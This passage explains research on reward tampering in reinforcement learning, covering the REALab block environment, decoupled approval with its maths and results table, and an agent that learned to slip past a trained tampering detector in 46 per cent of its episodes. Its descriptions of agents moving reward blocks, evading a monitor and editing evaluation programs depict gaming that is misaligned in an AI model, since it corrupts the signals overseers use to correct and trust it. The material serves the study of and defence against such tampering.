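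For example, if the base block stands at position 10 and the reward is 1, the environment places the second block at 11, and the agent reads 11 − 10 = 1. If the agent pushes the base block to 4, it reads 7. At the next step, the environment again places the second block relative to the base block's original position, so every later reward the agent reads will also be 6 too high. Moving only the second block changes the reading temporarily, because the environment soon puts it back.

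*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in this world. The agent learns from approval, a rating of how good an action is in the present situation, including its later consequences. It tries to get the best rating at each step, without adding up future ratings.

If the agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken, an action that tampers with the blocks can raise its own rating. Decoupled approval prevents this by drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the query. Only the query's rating changes the policy.

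Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 100 to the next rating the agent reads. An ordinary agent reads 1 after collecting an apple and 100 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent carries out each action half the time, regardless of which action it asks about, tampering adds an average of 50 to the ratings it reads for both actions. It reads an average of 51 for collecting apples and 50 for tampering, so it learns to collect apples.

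In general, let k be the query, s the situation, δ(s, k) the true approval and c the amount that tampering adds. One version of the method changes the policy in proportion to the rating, in the direction that makes the query more likely, written ∇log π(k | s). The average change is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The right-hand side can separate c from the query because the agent drew its two actions independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the pushes towards different actions cancel out on average. Tampering therefore contributes nothing to the average change.

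### Did the agents stop tampering?

In the main test, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that the agent could open by standing on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
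| Reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent was probably accidental. Decoupled approval did no worse than that agent. With Q-learning, another learning method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The results are averages over two training runs per agent.

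Most of the improvement in the table came without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered much less, because an agent that considers only the present step has no reason to walk to the blocks. These agents still moved the blocks when they happened to come close while collecting apples. Decoupling then reduced the tampering rate from 18 to 6 per cent.

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every tampering episode of an agent that had not trained against it. They then trained a new agent, penalising it and ending the episode whenever the network detected tampering. That agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of its episodes. A detector that works well for checking finished agents can stop working once agents train against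 it.

The mathematical guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating, so it does not cover an agent that can raise the rating of one particular action, for instance by convincing a supervisor that tampering is a good idea. The supervisor also has to judge actions the agent has not carried out, which may be harder than judging visible results.

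The approval in the experiment came from a neural network trained with access to the true reward, not from a human supervisor. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating a second would need more than three years to rate them all.

Decoupling protects the rating on its way to the agent but does not improve the rating itself. In *CoastRunners*, approval from a network trained on the game's score would still favour circling in the lagoon. A human supervisor could disapprove of circling, with or without decoupling.

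### What a locked environment hides

If an agent has no way to tamper, its behaviour does not show whether it would tamper if it could. Kumar and colleagues built REALab for this reason and describe it as a "unit test", a small check that a design should pass before anyone relies on it. Tampering in REALab is a warning, but an agent that does not tamper there may still do so in the real world, which offers far more ways to do it.

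An environment that allows tampering may still not reveal whether an agent would tamper. In several experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the blocks were so far from the apples that the agents did not explore enough to learn about tampering. The researchers had to adjust the distance, because otherwise they could have mistaken the agents' failure to discover tampering for good behaviour.

Atinafu and Cohen's lock on the score computation still lets the agent edit the evaluation program in its own folder, but the software records the edit and the official score comes from a clean copy elsewhere. A game environment could likewise give the agent a writable copy of the score and compute the reward from another copy. This would protect the reward and still reveal some attempts to change it. But an agent trained there would never gain anything by editing the writable copy, so it might leave that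 copy alone and still edit a score that did determine its reward.
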